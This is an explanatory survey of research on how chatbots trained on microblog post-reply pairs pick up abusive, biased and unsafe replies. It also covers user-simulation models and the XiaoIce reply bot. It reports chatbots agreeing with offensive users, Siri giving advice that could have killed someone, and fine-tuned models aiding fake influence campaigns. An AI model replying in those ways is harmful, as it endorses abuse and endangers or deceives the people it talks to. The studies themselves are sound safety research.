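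This argument fits an older result from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), the source of the second set of prompts. Further training on selected text made models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but they could still produce it in response to a prompt. The paper raised the question of whether a model can ever fully forget toxic text from pre-training. Li and colleagues start from a similar doubt. They argue that if later training mostly suppresses toxicity instead of erasing it, the model should at least represent toxicity clearly enough for developers to suppress it well.

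The experiment used small models and one extreme source. With more than 10% of 4chan text, the benefit of steering shrank, although the steered models remained less toxic than the clean one. Strong steering also damaged the model trained on 4chan text (error 3.23) more than the clean one. The toxicity scores came from an automatic classifier, which, like other classifiers, may misjudge dialect.

The argument is weaker still for post-reply pairs. Li and colleagues added forum text to a much larger body of ordinary writing, but an insulting reply in a dialogue corpus is a direct example of how to answer someone, and their experiment did not test that case. Many of the dialogue models built between 2011 and 2022 also received no safety training after training on their pairs. The first two rows are the relevant ones for those models, and in both, adding toxic text only made the output worse.

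## How models learn offensive and biased replies

A chatbot trained on post-reply pairs can learn to copy abusive wording, agree with someone else's abuse, or answer a person in danger as a careless stranger online might. Filters that look for bad words mainly catch the copied abuse. The other two kinds of reply may be as mild as "me too" and are harmful because of the post they answer.

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) names three safety problems. In the instigator effect, a system produces harmful content itself, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016. In the yea-sayer effect, it agrees with a harmful message or otherwise responds badly to one. When researchers told another Microsoft chatbot, Zo, that women exaggerate their problems at work, it answered "Heck women :(". In the impostor effect, a system gives unsafe advice when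 a mistake could be dangerous. In one test, a person taking the painkiller OxyContin asked Apple's assistant Siri how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the person concluded that they could drink until then, which could have killed them.

These categories describe what a system does, whatever the cause. Siri, for example, did not learn its mistake from microblogs. Dinan and colleagues warn against blaming the data alone. Developers usually test whether a chatbot seems human or engaging, which doesn't penalise unsafe replies. But post-reply pairs can contribute to all three problems, because likelihood training makes the replies in the corpus more probable, whether they are insults, cheers for an insult, or jokes in reply to a desperate post.

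### Copying abusive wording

In the most direct evidence from Weibo, Wang, Ke and colleagues found that a model trained on the STC corpus produced five times as many words from their blocklist as a model trained on LCCC, their cleaned corpus. Neither this ratio nor the 60% of STC conversations that contain a listed item measures abuse, because the blocklist also covers harmless items such as symbols, emoji and people's names. The researchers do not say how much of the difference between the two models comes from such items.

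The LCCC model produced some listed words even though cleaning had removed every conversation that contained one. The team first trained its models on novels, which may well contain some of these words. The models also write one Chinese character at a time, so they can assemble a listed word from characters they learned elsewhere. If the team fine-tuned the LCCC model on STC before this comparison, as it did for its other tests, that would also have brought listed words back.

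In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) ran an automatic classifier on the Twitter conversations that Ritter, Cherry and Dolan had collected by 2010. They then trained two recurrent networks on these conversations and classified the networks' replies. The second network, VHRED, adds random numbers to its input, much as a CVAE does.

| Text | Offensive language | Hate speech |
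|---|---|---|
| Twitter conversations | 3.63% | 0.63% |
| HRED, beam search | 0.21% | 0.01% |
| VHRED, beam search | 0.48% | 0.06% |
| HRED, random sampling | 4.06% | 0.65% |
| VHRED, random sampling | 3.60% | 0.47% |

The networks' replies were about as offensive as those of the people in the corpus when generated by random sampling, but far less offensive when generated by beam search. This is probably because insults come in many forms, and a generic reply is more probable than any one of them. The generic replies of early chatbots therefore hid much of the abuse they had learned, and sampling, the easiest way to make replies less vague, also makes them more offensive.

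The classifier made mistakes, such as flagging advice about "killing" a computer process in a technical support corpus, which the researchers corrected. It may also have misjudged dialect. But it scored the tweets and the networks' replies the same way, so the similarity between the human and sampled rates is probably real. It flagged 4.50% of Reddit's political discussions as offensive and 2.38% as hate speech. These Twitter conversations had nearly as much offensive language but only about a quarter as much hate speech.

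### What COLD found in Chinese chatbots

In *COLD*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tested how Chinese models respond to heated subjects. Their dataset has 37,480 comments about race, gender and region from Weibo and Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Nearly half are offensive, a higher rate than is usual on either site, because the researchers searched for such comments after finding them rare in ordinary data. They trained a detector on the dataset, gave the comments to several models as prompts, and used the detector to judge the replies.

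| Model | Offensive replies to harmless comments | Offensive replies to offensive comments | Average reply, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPM, trained on general Chinese text | 21.0% | 43.4% | 45.7 |
| CDial-GPT (base), trained on LCCC | 5.3% | 20.5% | 19.9 |
| EVA, trained on several platforms | 3.2% | 18.6% | 13.4 |

An offensive comment made CDial-GPT about four times as likely to reply offensively, and EVA about six times as likely. Both still replied offensively less often than CPM, a general language model. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the dialogue models learned from carefully cleaned data and because CPM writes longer replies, which are more likely to contain something offensive.

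Length could account for more of the gap than it seems. Across all comments, 10.8% of EVA's replies and 32.1% of CPM's were offensive. Suppose every extra character adds the same risk. If EVA wrote replies as long as CPM's, the share of offensive ones would be

$$1-(1-0.108)^{45.7/13.4}\approx 0.32$$

This is almost exactly CPM's rate. The calculation is crude because real insults are not spread evenly through a text, but it makes the comparison weak evidence that cleaning helps.

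The models also gave many offensive replies to comments that oppose prejudice. In further tests, CPM produced more offensive text after prompts containing either "disgust" or "not disgust" than after those containing "not like", so it seems to have reacted to the strong word and ignored the negation. But the detector has a similar weakness, and correctly classified only 38% of the comments opposing prejudice as harmless. Its errors were often on comments that mention a prejudice before rejecting it, so it might well have also misclassified replies that agreed prejudice is wrong.

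Keyword matching worked much worse than the detector. Deng and colleagues tried a public list of 14,000 sensitive words on their test comments, 40% of which were offensive. Of the comments the list flagged, 44% were offensive, little better than picking comments at random. The list also missed 37% of the offensive comments. LCCC uses a different blocklist, and these comments were unusually hard to classify because nearly all of them discuss sensitive groups. Still, a corpus with no listed words may contain many insults.

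### Agreeing with an offensive message

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied agreement between comments in ToxiChat, their collection of 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019. Half the threads came from communities known for offensive content and half from Reddit as a whole. Each half contained 500 threads drawn at random and 500 whose last comment a classifier had flagged as offensive. The researchers had DialoGPT and GPT-3, a general language model, add a reply to every thread. Five paid workers then judged whether each comment was offensive and whether it agreed with each earlier one. A label counted if at least two workers chose it.

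People agreed with 42% of the offensive comments they answered, but with only 13% of the safe ones. In a larger automatic analysis of 5 million threads, Reddit users were also about three times as likely to agree with offensive comments as with safe ones. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

Baheti and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to answer an offensive comment unless they agree with it. In an invented example, 1,000 people read a post that insults some group, and 50 of them agree with it. If 40% of those who agree reply and 2% of the others do, the post gets 20 approving replies and 19 from everyone else. About half the replies support the insult, although only 5% of readers do. Readers who disliked the post but didn't reply produce no post-reply pairs, so a model trained on the replies learns nothing from them.

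As a result, the data contains few objections. When the researchers searched the 5 million threads for training examples, their classifier confidently identified only about 10,000 replies that disagreed with the comment above. The examples they used included about 75,000 replies that agreed.

GPT-3 learned from general text, so training on dialogue pairs alone cannot explain its behaviour. The researchers also introduced each thread to it as a Reddit conversation, which encouraged replies in the style of a Reddit user.

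DialoGPT's developers removed threads containing offensive phrases from its training data. This reduced swearing, but workers still judged 179 of the model's 2,000 replies offensive. Only about six of those contained a word or phrase from a list of 378 bad ones, compared with two thirds of the offensive comments by Reddit users. GPT-3 gave 389 offensive replies, and about 40% of them contained a listed word or phrase.

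### Does the Reddit result apply to Weibo and Twitter?

Models trained on microblog replies probably also learn some bias towards agreement, because the training method is the same and microblog users also choose which posts to answer. The size of the bias could be quite different, though. Reddit groups people into communities by interest, and half of ToxiChat comes from communities chosen for their offensive content, where many readers presumably share the commenter's views. On Twitter, an offensive post can spread to people who hate it and draw many angry replies. A model trained on those pairs would learn to attack more than to agree. A post seen only by the writer's followers could attract mostly supportive replies.

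Baheti and colleagues compare their data with Twitter threads labelled for stance, from a 2017 competition. Those threads are about rumours, and the 4,519 labels show whether people support or deny the first tweet's claim, so they can't be used to estimate how often Twitter users endorse insults. The 42% figure therefore describes only the Reddit threads, and applying it to STC or NTT's tweets would require a new count.

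### Replies that are unsafe only in context

The reply "I think so" is harmless on its own, but it endorses racism when it answers a post claiming that an ethnic group is violent. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents DiaSafety, a dataset of 11,492 English post-reply pairs that includes such cases. Most of the pairs come from Reddit, and the rest come from existing datasets or were written by chatbots. All the replies are meant to look safe on their own, but 45% are unsafe as answers to the post.

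Besides replies that agree with the user, the dataset includes examples of the impostor effect. In one, a user asks whether suicide is the only way out, and the reply calls it a good option, which also agrees with the user. Other replies give medical advice that a general chatbot isn't qualified to give.

Sun and colleagues trained detectors with and without the post to find out how much it matters. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of unsafe replies that a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

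| Kind of unsafe reply | Post and reply | Reply alone |
|---|---|---|
| Insults the user indirectly | 85.2 | 63.0 |
| Ignores a risk to the user's health | 77.2 | 59.2 |
| Gives unqualified medical advice | 94.5 | 90.9 |
| Agrees with a toxic message | 94.5 | 80.9 |
| Expresses a biased opinion | 66.0 | 48.6 |

Without the post, the detector did worse in every category. The drop was smallest for medical advice, because a reply that recommends a treatment usually names it. The scores for medical advice and agreement may be too high. People labelled the other three categories, but software trained to recognise advice and agreement labelled these two, so the detector may have partly relearned the software's rules.

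Ready-made detectors were poor at identifying unsafe replies. Perspective API, a widely used service for scoring toxic text, had an F1 score of only 11.5 on unsafe replies when it received the reply alone, compared with 48.1 for random guessing. Adding the post raised that score to 57.7 but lowered the score on safe replies from 70.2 to 58.8. The drop was probably caused by toxic words in the post, which would also lead the service to flag a reply that objects to them.

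Sun and colleagues then tested three English chatbots, DialoGPT, Plato-2 and Facebook's Blenderbot. Blenderbot was the safest overall, but not when the user's message was toxic, because it tended to agree with the user. The researchers suspect that it did this because it was trained to express empathy. Larger versions were no safer than smaller ones, perhaps because smaller models give vaguer replies. Switching between two kinds of random sampling also made little difference to safety. This doesn't conflict with the Twitter experiment of Henderson and colleagues, who compared sampling with beam search.

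*Towards Identifying Social Bias in Dialog Systems* (Zhou, Deng et al., 2022) presents CDialBias, a dataset of 28,343 labelled Chinese question-reply pairs about race, gender, region and occupation. The pairs all come from Zhihu, so none are from microblogs. In one pair, someone asks whether the Bai people of Dali are all bad-tempered, and the reply warns against generalising. In another, someone asks whether female students get better grades, and the reply claims that the university's researchers are all men and its teachers all women.

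About a quarter of the replies, which were found by searching for sensitive topics, were labelled biased. One labeller's objection was enough for a reply to get this label. Only 454 replies (1.6%) argue against prejudice, so a model trained on these pairs, like one trained on Reddit, would have few examples of how to object.

About 39% of the replies in CDialBias make sense only alongside the question they answer. Giving the detector the question raised its score on these replies from 53.3 to 55.6 but lowered it on self-contained replies from 70.4 to 67.8, so the overall score hardly changed. Context mattered far more in DiaSafety because Sun and colleagues had selected replies that look harmless without it. A developer who checks replies without their context would therefore miss most of the unsafe replies in DiaSafety, but perhaps few of the biased replies on a site like Zhihu, where people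 often state their prejudices in full.

Zhou, Deng and colleagues also used their detectors to test several Chinese dialogue and language models, and found social bias in them. Their best detector scored about 60 on biased replies, so small differences between models' results would be weak evidence that one is more biased than another.

None of these datasets measures how Weibo or Twitter users answer people in danger. Microblogs do contain material for the impostor effect, such as the reply recommending levofloxacin that LCCC's blocklist was designed to catch. But a blocklist can remove a "haha" or a "me too" from under a desperate post only by removing it from under every post. LCCC's rule against stock replies does this for some of them, though its purpose is to make replies more interesting rather than safer.

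### Comparing the remedies

Removing offensive text from the training data makes a model less likely to copy it, as the results for LCCC and DialoGPT suggest, but does much less to change how the model responds to abuse. Dinan and colleagues cite an experiment by Cercas Curry and Rieser in which chatbots trained on clean data could still seem flirtatious when users abused them, and sometimes responded aggressively. A filtered corpus may contain few examples of calm answers to insults, because the filter removes each insult together with its answer.

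Developers can instead train the model further on replies chosen for their safety. Baheti and colleagues did this with DialoGPT, using replies that their classifiers had labelled as safe. On 500 offensive threads, the share of replies classified as offensive fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, but agreement rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. A reply such as "yeah, I know" can be labelled safe because its words are inoffensive, even when it agrees with an offensive comment. When the researchers chose replies that were both safe and neutral towards the previous comment, 18.2% of the model's replies were offensive and 9.0% showed agreement, both lower than before the extra training.

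The researchers also tried control labels. During training, a label such as "safe" or "neutral" precedes each reply. When the model is in use, the developer supplies the label for the kind of reply they want. Two people then judged the main systems on 250 offensive threads, and a third settled their disagreements.

| System | Plausible | Agrees | Disagrees | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 65.2% | 21.2% | 7.2% | 26.0% |
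| DialoGPT trained on safe, neutral replies | 77.2% | 17.2% | 8.4% | 18.4% |
| DialoGPT with control labels | 84.0% | 21.6% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Blenderbot | 91.2% | 26.0% | 14.4% | 13.6% |

The paper's headline result is a 19% relative reduction in agreement with offensive comments. The model trained on safe, neutral replies agreed 17.2% of the time, down from 21.2%. That is 43 replies instead of 53, a difference that could easily be chance. The fall in offensive replies from 65 to 46, or 29%, is more convincing. Control labels barely reduced either kind of reply.

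Blenderbot was the least offensive and agreed the most, which matches its results on DiaSafety. Part of the difference in agreement may come from its more coherent replies. About a third of DialoGPT's replies made no sense in context, and such replies are less likely to agree with anything. Training a weak chatbot to write more coherently could therefore raise its measured agreement with abuse, even if the training changed nothing else about how it responds to abuse.

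Other methods work while the model generates a reply. Developers can block listed words, or favour words to which a second model, trained on toxic text, assigns a low probability. Blocking words has the same weakness as keyword filtering, since most of DialoGPT's insults contained no listed words.

The last option is to use a classifier to check both the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and to give a stock response if either is offensive. Dinan and colleagues describe a comparison in which this was the most successful of several remedies, including cleaner training data and word blocking. Checking the user's message helps against the yea-sayer effect, because the chatbot gives the stock response instead of agreeing with an offensive message.

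False alarms are the main drawback of filtering replies with a detector. The detector built by Deng and colleagues caught 85% of offensive comments in their test but wrongly flagged 21% of harmless ones. If it checked 1,000 replies as difficult as those comments, 100 of them offensive, it would block 85 offensive replies and 189 harmless ones. Ordinary small talk would cause fewer false alarms, but a user who wants to discuss racism or feminism would keep getting a stock response. People who describe prejudice in order to oppose it would be especially likely to get one.

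Sun and colleagues propose checking replies in two steps. An ordinary detector first flags replies that are offensive in themselves, and a second detector then classifies the remaining replies together with the post. This worked better than using one detector for both steps. Their classifier scored 85.7 overall on DiaSafety, compared with 79.9 for an existing detector with the same extra training.

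A stock response also has to suit the problem. Dinan and colleagues cite a study in which avoidance, such as changing the subject, was the best way to prevent repeated abuse from users, but it would be a poor response to someone who has just mentioned suicide. They recommend that a system recognise such situations and act accordingly, for example by consulting a human expert, which requires more than a list of topics to avoid.

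### Evidence on newer chat models

DialoGPT, CDial-GPT and EVA date from 2019 to 2021. Developers now usually train chat models further on how to handle abusive or dangerous requests, so the rates above do not describe the systems people use in 2026.

The first of these newer systems still showed bias. *BiasAsker* (2023) describes a test whose questions combine social groups with prejudiced claims about them, in English and Chinese. Some of the claims come from a dataset of posts from Twitter, Reddit and hate sites. The questions were designed to provoke bias, and in the worst result among widely used chatbots, 32.83% of them did.

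*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2025) reports social identity bias, which concerns how a model writes about "us" and "them", in controlled tests. To see whether this bias persists in real use, the researchers also picked out the assistant's sentences about an ingroup or an outgroup from Chinese conversations in WildChat, a large collection of chats between users and an AI assistant. They analysed each sentence without the surrounding conversation, so a hostile sentence could come from a story or a translation that the user had asked for.

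Detecting offensive replies in Chinese still depends partly on older data. *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (2026) uses COLD, a dataset of single comments without context, as its main training set. A detector trained on COLD can learn to recognise an insult but not a reply that endorses one.

These studies show that bias persisted in newer systems, but unlike ToxiChat, they do not measure whether a model agrees with offensive users more often than with polite ones. Baheti and colleagues published their 2,000 threads, so anyone could repeat the comparison on a current model. However, the threads have been public since 2021, so a current model may have been trained on them.

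## Microblog text in large language models

Large language models no longer depend on post-reply pairs for their conversational style. Researchers still train models directly on microblog replies, but now mainly to imitate social media users.

### From half the training data to an unknown share

As late as 2022, conversations made up half of the pre-training data for two of Google's largest models. The LaMDA paper reports that 50% of the data was dialogue from public forums, and the rest was web pages, Wikipedia and documents about programming. The paper on PaLM, a larger general-purpose model, reports that social media conversations in many languages also made up 50%, or about 390 billion of 780 billion tokens. Neither paper breaks down the conversations by platform, so 50% is only an upper limit on the share of microblog text.

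By then developers had started to teach conversational behaviour separately. A network trained on post-reply pairs learns how people tend to reply, and people on Weibo may well answer a question with a joke. To get helpful answers, developers can instead pay people to write requests with good answers, and fine-tune the model on those. They can also use preference training, in which people or another model choose the better answers. In OpenAI's 2022 study of InstructGPT, labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of ordinary GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

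The method also needs far less text than the dialogue corpora contained. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which small amounts of high-quality data were enough to change a model's manner. The change can be shallow because it comes from so little data, and later training on other data can undo it.

Developers often keep their training mixtures secret, so it is hard to tell how much microblog text current models are trained on. X tells users that it may train Grok on their public posts, but this does not show what share of the training data those posts make up. Xing and colleagues calculate that social and user-generated material makes up 17.24% of The Pile, a published 825 GiB text collection from 2020. That figure is of little use for estimating the share of microblog text, because none of The Pile's 22 parts is a collection of tweets or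 Weibo posts. It equals the combined shares of Stack Exchange, Hacker News, a technical chat archive, YouTube subtitles and web pages linked from Reddit.

### The "brain rot" experiment

Xing and colleagues tested whether further training on tweets harms a model that already works well. They called this harm "brain rot", a popular term for what trivial online content supposedly does to people. They selected "junk" in two ways from a million public posts written between 2021 and 2023.

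The first definition uses popularity and length. Junk tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, while the control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. For the second definition, which uses content, GPT-4o-mini separated thoughtful or informative tweets from junk such as clickbait, conspiracy theories and boasts about exotic holidays. Its labels matched those of three human annotators 76% of the time.

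Each training set contained about 1.2 million tokens. The researchers continued pre-training four models on these sets, which had different proportions of junk and control tweets, and then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B, where "B" stands for billions of parameters.

As the share of short, popular tweets in its training data rose from 0% to 100%, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on hard school science questions fell from 72.1% to 57.2% when it was asked to reason step by step. The decline was gradual, with accuracy at 71.2% when these tweets made up one-fifth of the data and 64.1% at four-fifths. The model's risk score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 68.0 to 88.8 out of 100, as judged by GPT-4o. The score barely changed at one-fifth, jumped to 89.0 at one-half, and then levelled off.

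These figures compare one kind of tweet with another. The researchers also tested a version of the model with the same instruction training but no tweets, and versions trained on random tweets or on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages.

| Text used for continual pre-training | Reasoning accuracy | Finding facts in long texts | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Web pages (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
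| Long, unpopular tweets (control) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular tweets (junk) | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Even the control tweets raised the risk score, from 61.4 to 68.0, and web pages from C4 raised it further. This fits earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. The web pages also lowered reasoning, by about half of the 20 points lost with junk tweets. Junk tweets lowered reasoning by 9.4 points more than C4 did, a smaller gap than the 14.9 points in the headline comparison.

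The long-text scores are better evidence of a problem with tweets themselves. Training on web pages lowered these scores only slightly, while training on random tweets caused most of the drop seen with junk, probably because tweets are short. Half of those in the collection have about 30 tokens or fewer. The random sample best represents what a developer would get from an unfiltered crawl, because fewer than 3% of the tweets passed the popularity threshold.

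Under the second definition, training on junk alone lowered reasoning from 76.6% to 67.7%, but the loss disappeared when one-fifth of the tweets were good. The risk score was 83.8 after training on good tweets alone and 84.4 after junk alone, so thoughtful tweets weakened the model's refusals about as much as clickbait did.

### Lost ability or a tweet's manner?

Some of the fall in reasoning accuracy may have occurred because the model learned to answer briefly from the million tokens of short posts it was trained on. Without the instruction to reason step by step, the junk-trained model scored only 4.6 points lower than the control on the same questions. When Xing and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to sort the junk-trained model's wrong step-by-step answers, about three quarters contained no reasoning.

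Length explains only part of the effect. Only 30% of the mistakes made by a model trained on short tweets, selected regardless of popularity, lacked reasoning. Selecting tweets by popularity alone also hurt reasoning more than selecting by length alone, with gaps between junk and control of 16.6 and 10.0 points respectively. Length had the larger effect on the risk score, with a gap of 28.6 points against 6.4 for popularity. The popular, short tweets were angrier and more negative in tone than the control tweets, which may help explain the effect of popularity, but the researchers did not test tone separately.

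Fine-tuning on 50,000 instructions, with nearly five times as many tokens as the junk, only partly repaired the model. Its gap with the tweet-free version narrowed from 20.0 to 17.3 points in reasoning, from 22.9 to 9 on long texts and from 27.4 to 17.4 in risk, so reasoning recovered least. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answers made them worse. Criticism from the stronger GPT-4o-mini brought the rate of skipped reasoning back to about normal, but GPT-4o-mini may also have supplied some of the missing knowledge and logic.

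### How far the result extends

The other models suffered less than Llama. The table compares training on control tweets with training on short, popular ones.

| Model | Reasoning, control → junk | AdvBench risk, control → junk |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 → 57.2 | 68.0 → 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 → 83.5 | 43.2 → 44.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 → 86.4 | 39.0 → 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 → 31.4 | 71.2 → 88.0 |

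All eight changes are for the worse, which is some evidence of a real effect. The average loss in reasoning is 7.5 points, half of Llama's. The paper's finding that junk gives models "dark traits" also varies by model. Llama's score for psychopathy on a multiple-choice personality test was 2.2 without tweets, 39.7 with control tweets and 75.7 with junk, but Qwen2.5 7B never scored above 3.

Xing and colleagues combine results across models into effect sizes, which divide the average difference between junk and control by the spread among models. They treat values above 0.3 as non-trivial. They tested only four models, three of them from the Qwen family, so the effect sizes are a weak guide to how another model would react. The paper also gives two sets of scores for what appear to be the same Llama runs, and some differ by about five points. Llama's 14.9-point drop is much larger than that,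 but the smaller changes in the Qwen models might be partly due to chance.

All four models are small by current standards. The researchers also trained one larger model, Llama 3 70B, on junk, and its accuracy on the hard science questions fell from 57.8% to 52.7%. They compared it only with the original model, so further training on any text could have caused the drop. Training settings also matter. Lowering the learning rate tenfold, which makes each update to the model smaller, shrank the gap between junk and control on long texts from 18.7 points to 4.3 for Llama 3 8B.

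The experiment also used single posts, so it provides no direct evidence about post-reply pairs. The last round of training before testing used only tweets, and a company that mixes some tweets into trillions of other tokens might see no effect. Replies are often shorter than posts, so a late round of training on pairs alone could plausibly do similar damage to long-text skills, but that would need a separate experiment.

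### Imitating social media users

The rudeness, brevity and odd opinions in microblog replies are faults in a helpful assistant, but they are useful to social scientists who want to simulate how people behave online. Several groups have returned to post-reply pairs for this purpose.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, measured how well nine openly available models can pass for particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. For X, they took 20 real replies from each of 250 users. Each model received the post being answered and a description of the user, which GPT-4o had written from the user's earlier replies, and wrote a one-sentence reply. The researchers then trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and AI replies. Its accuracy was at least 85% for every model on every platform, and was lowest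 on X.

Models without instruction training were harder to detect than those with it, which suggests that training a model to be a good assistant makes it worse at imitating users. A 70-billion-parameter Llama did no better than smaller models. Toxicity was one of the best clues to whether a model or a user had written a text, presumably because the models were more polite. The dialogue models of 2019 to 2021, by contrast, copied users' insults.

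Pagan and colleagues then tried to improve the imitations. Showing a model ten of the user's own replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning tended to make instruction-tuned models harder to detect, but it made some of the others easier. When the researchers also generated 20 replies and kept the one that a second classifier scored as most human-like, the first classifier's accuracy fell to roughly 70–80%.

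The replies that looked more human were slightly less similar in meaning to what the user had actually written. On X, the typical similarity fell from 0.18 to 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match. Pagan and colleagues see a trade-off between sounding human and matching the meaning of human replies. A post has many suitable replies, and even the user's friends might fail to guess which one that user would write, so the low scores are not as bad as they look.

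### What fine-tuning on posts and replies improves

The dataset that Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) describe in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* is the closest successor to the old pair corpora. They collected political tweets and direct replies in English and German from the first half of 2023 and grouped the replies by user. Each example contains three posts with the user's replies, followed by a fourth post that the model has to answer. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 5,000 examples per language, training it only to produce the final reply, as was done with the corpora of the 2010s. The three earlier pairs show how the same person writes, information that the older corpora usually lacked.

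*BluePrint* (Bück-Kaeffer, Chooi et al., 2025) uses data from Bluesky, a microblog similar to X. The researchers gathered 6.8 million actions by 236,331 users during the Canadian election campaign of March 2025 and trained models to predict a user's next action as well as the text. Only 46,913 of the actions (0.7%) are replies, and most are follows, likes and new posts. To protect privacy, the researchers grouped similar users and trained models to imitate a group instead of a person. They did not separate people from automated accounts, so some of the supposedly human text may be AI-written.

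*The Silicon Society Cookbook* (Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026) later used the same data for simulated social networks. *From Individuals to Crowds* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on Weibo users' comments about news events. Each comment is paired with a hashtag rather than another user's post, so these are not post-reply pairs either.

The table compares models with and without fine-tuning. All figures are out of 100. The Weibo figures are averages across three news events. The second Weibo figure comes from the researchers' own version of fine-tuning, which adapts to the topic and the user.

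| Study | What it measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Münker and colleagues, English | How well a classifier recognised the AI replies (F1) | 80.0 | 63.8 |
| Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues, 2025 | How often people picked out the human post | 71.9 | 56.0 |
| Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues, 2025 | Predicting the user's next action (F1) | 33.1 | 35.5 |
| Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues, 2026 | How often a classifier recognised whole threads | 99.99 | 95.3 |
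| Zhang and colleagues | How often the comment had the same emotion as the user's | 19.1 | 42.4 |

Fine-tuning clearly made the models' style more like that of real users. Before fine-tuning, the model used by Münker and colleagues wrote more complicated sentences than real users and sounded more cheerful. Fine-tuning reduced the overall differences from human text. On Weibo, Qwen tended to write optimistic, politically correct comments before fine-tuning, while the fine-tuned versions were more sarcastic and mentioned personal experiences. People shown one real Bluesky post and one generated by the best fine-tuned model did little better than chance at telling them apart.

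Classifiers still found patterns that readers missed. A whole thread gives them more text than a single post, which may explain much of the gap between 56% and 95.3%. These classifiers also had the advantage of training on output from the models they had to recognise.

Training helped much less with predicting what people do. The model's forecasts of whether a Bluesky user would like, repost, follow or ignore something barely improved. Even the best Weibo model, choosing among seven emotions, was wrong more than half the time. A realistic comment can therefore express a view the user would not hold, which is a serious flaw in a simulation of public opinion.

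Another risk is that researchers who simulate networks could reach very different conclusions about how easily opinions spread, depending on whether they use a fine-tuned model or the original. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, agents based on fine-tuned Qwen changed their survey answers nearly four times as often as agents based on the original model. The study has no matching data on real people, so it can't show which rate is more realistic.

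### Research tools and fake crowds

Platforms usually test a new way of recommending posts on part of their audience, and discover any harm after it has happened. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing such changes first on up to 1,000 simulated users trained on data from X and Weibo. Its preference training treats the real user's action as the preferred answer and the language model's own different answers as the rejected ones. The model therefore learns to behave less like an assistant and more like the people on the platform, which is the reverse of what preference training is usually for.

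The same training would help someone run a covert influence campaign. Dawkins and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on single tweets, designed their experiment around astroturfing, or faked public support. They gave the models a subject and an opinion to express, on issues such as abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. The fine-tuning tweets came from 2019 and covered random topics, so an attacker needs examples of how people write but not of the argument itself. Fact-checking is little defence against faked support, because the individual posts may be true or simply state an opinion.

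These tests measure whether posts pass as human, not whether they change anyone's mind. But a fake crowd may only need to look real, so the weaknesses in the table matter less there. Social scientists need simulated users to share real users' opinions, while people running a campaign choose the opinion in advance and need only the style, which fine-tuning improves most.

As precautions, Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues published their anonymised data under a research-only licence, offered users a form for requesting deletion, and did not release the trained models. Withholding the models gives limited protection once the data is available, since Münker and colleagues needed only about 100 minutes on one graphics processor to fine-tune theirs. They acknowledge that their work could help manipulators, and that the people whose replies they used never agreed to let a model copy their writing style.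 X's current terms forbid using its posts to fine-tune large models, but that rule is more likely to stop universities than people already running fake accounts.

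## Reply bots in public use: XiaoIce, Tay, Comment Robert and Grok

Microsoft, Weibo and xAI have all run chatbots that reply to people on public microblogs, and users have complained about each of them. Training data is an obvious possible cause, because people on these platforms write similar replies. But a bot's replies also depend on the text it receives while running, its developers' instructions, and the rules for when it posts.

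A bot built on a language model draws its reply $y$ from

$$P_\theta(y\mid x,c,s)$$

Here $x$ is the post, $c$ is any other text the program receives at that moment, such as earlier messages in the thread, and $s$ is the developers' instructions. A fault learned from a corpus is in the parameters $\theta$, so it should recur under many posts until the developers retrain the model or block the replies. A fault with a live cause comes from $x$, $c$ or $s$ and should stop when that text changes. The formula doesn't include the rules for when to post, which can annoy people even if every reply is polite.

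In Deng and colleagues' tests of Chinese chatbots, offensive comments made CDial-GPT about four times as likely to reply offensively, although its parameters stayed the same. The input caused the increase, though training determined how the model reacted to it. Outsiders can't run such a test on a company's bot as it was on the day of an incident, so they have to rely on the company's explanation, on screenshots, and on whether the offending words were already in the bot's input.

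### XiaoIce and its store of replies

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, whose name means "little ice", on the messaging app WeChat at the end of May 2014. Tencent, which owns WeChat, removed it six days later and accused it of collecting users' phone numbers and addresses, which Microsoft denied. XiaoIce then moved to Weibo and soon had more than 400,000 followers. According to Global Voices' *Meet Xiaobing, the (Fun? Annoying? Creepy?) Chatbot Taking Over China's Weibo*, Microsoft based XiaoIce on 15 million pieces of real online conversation.

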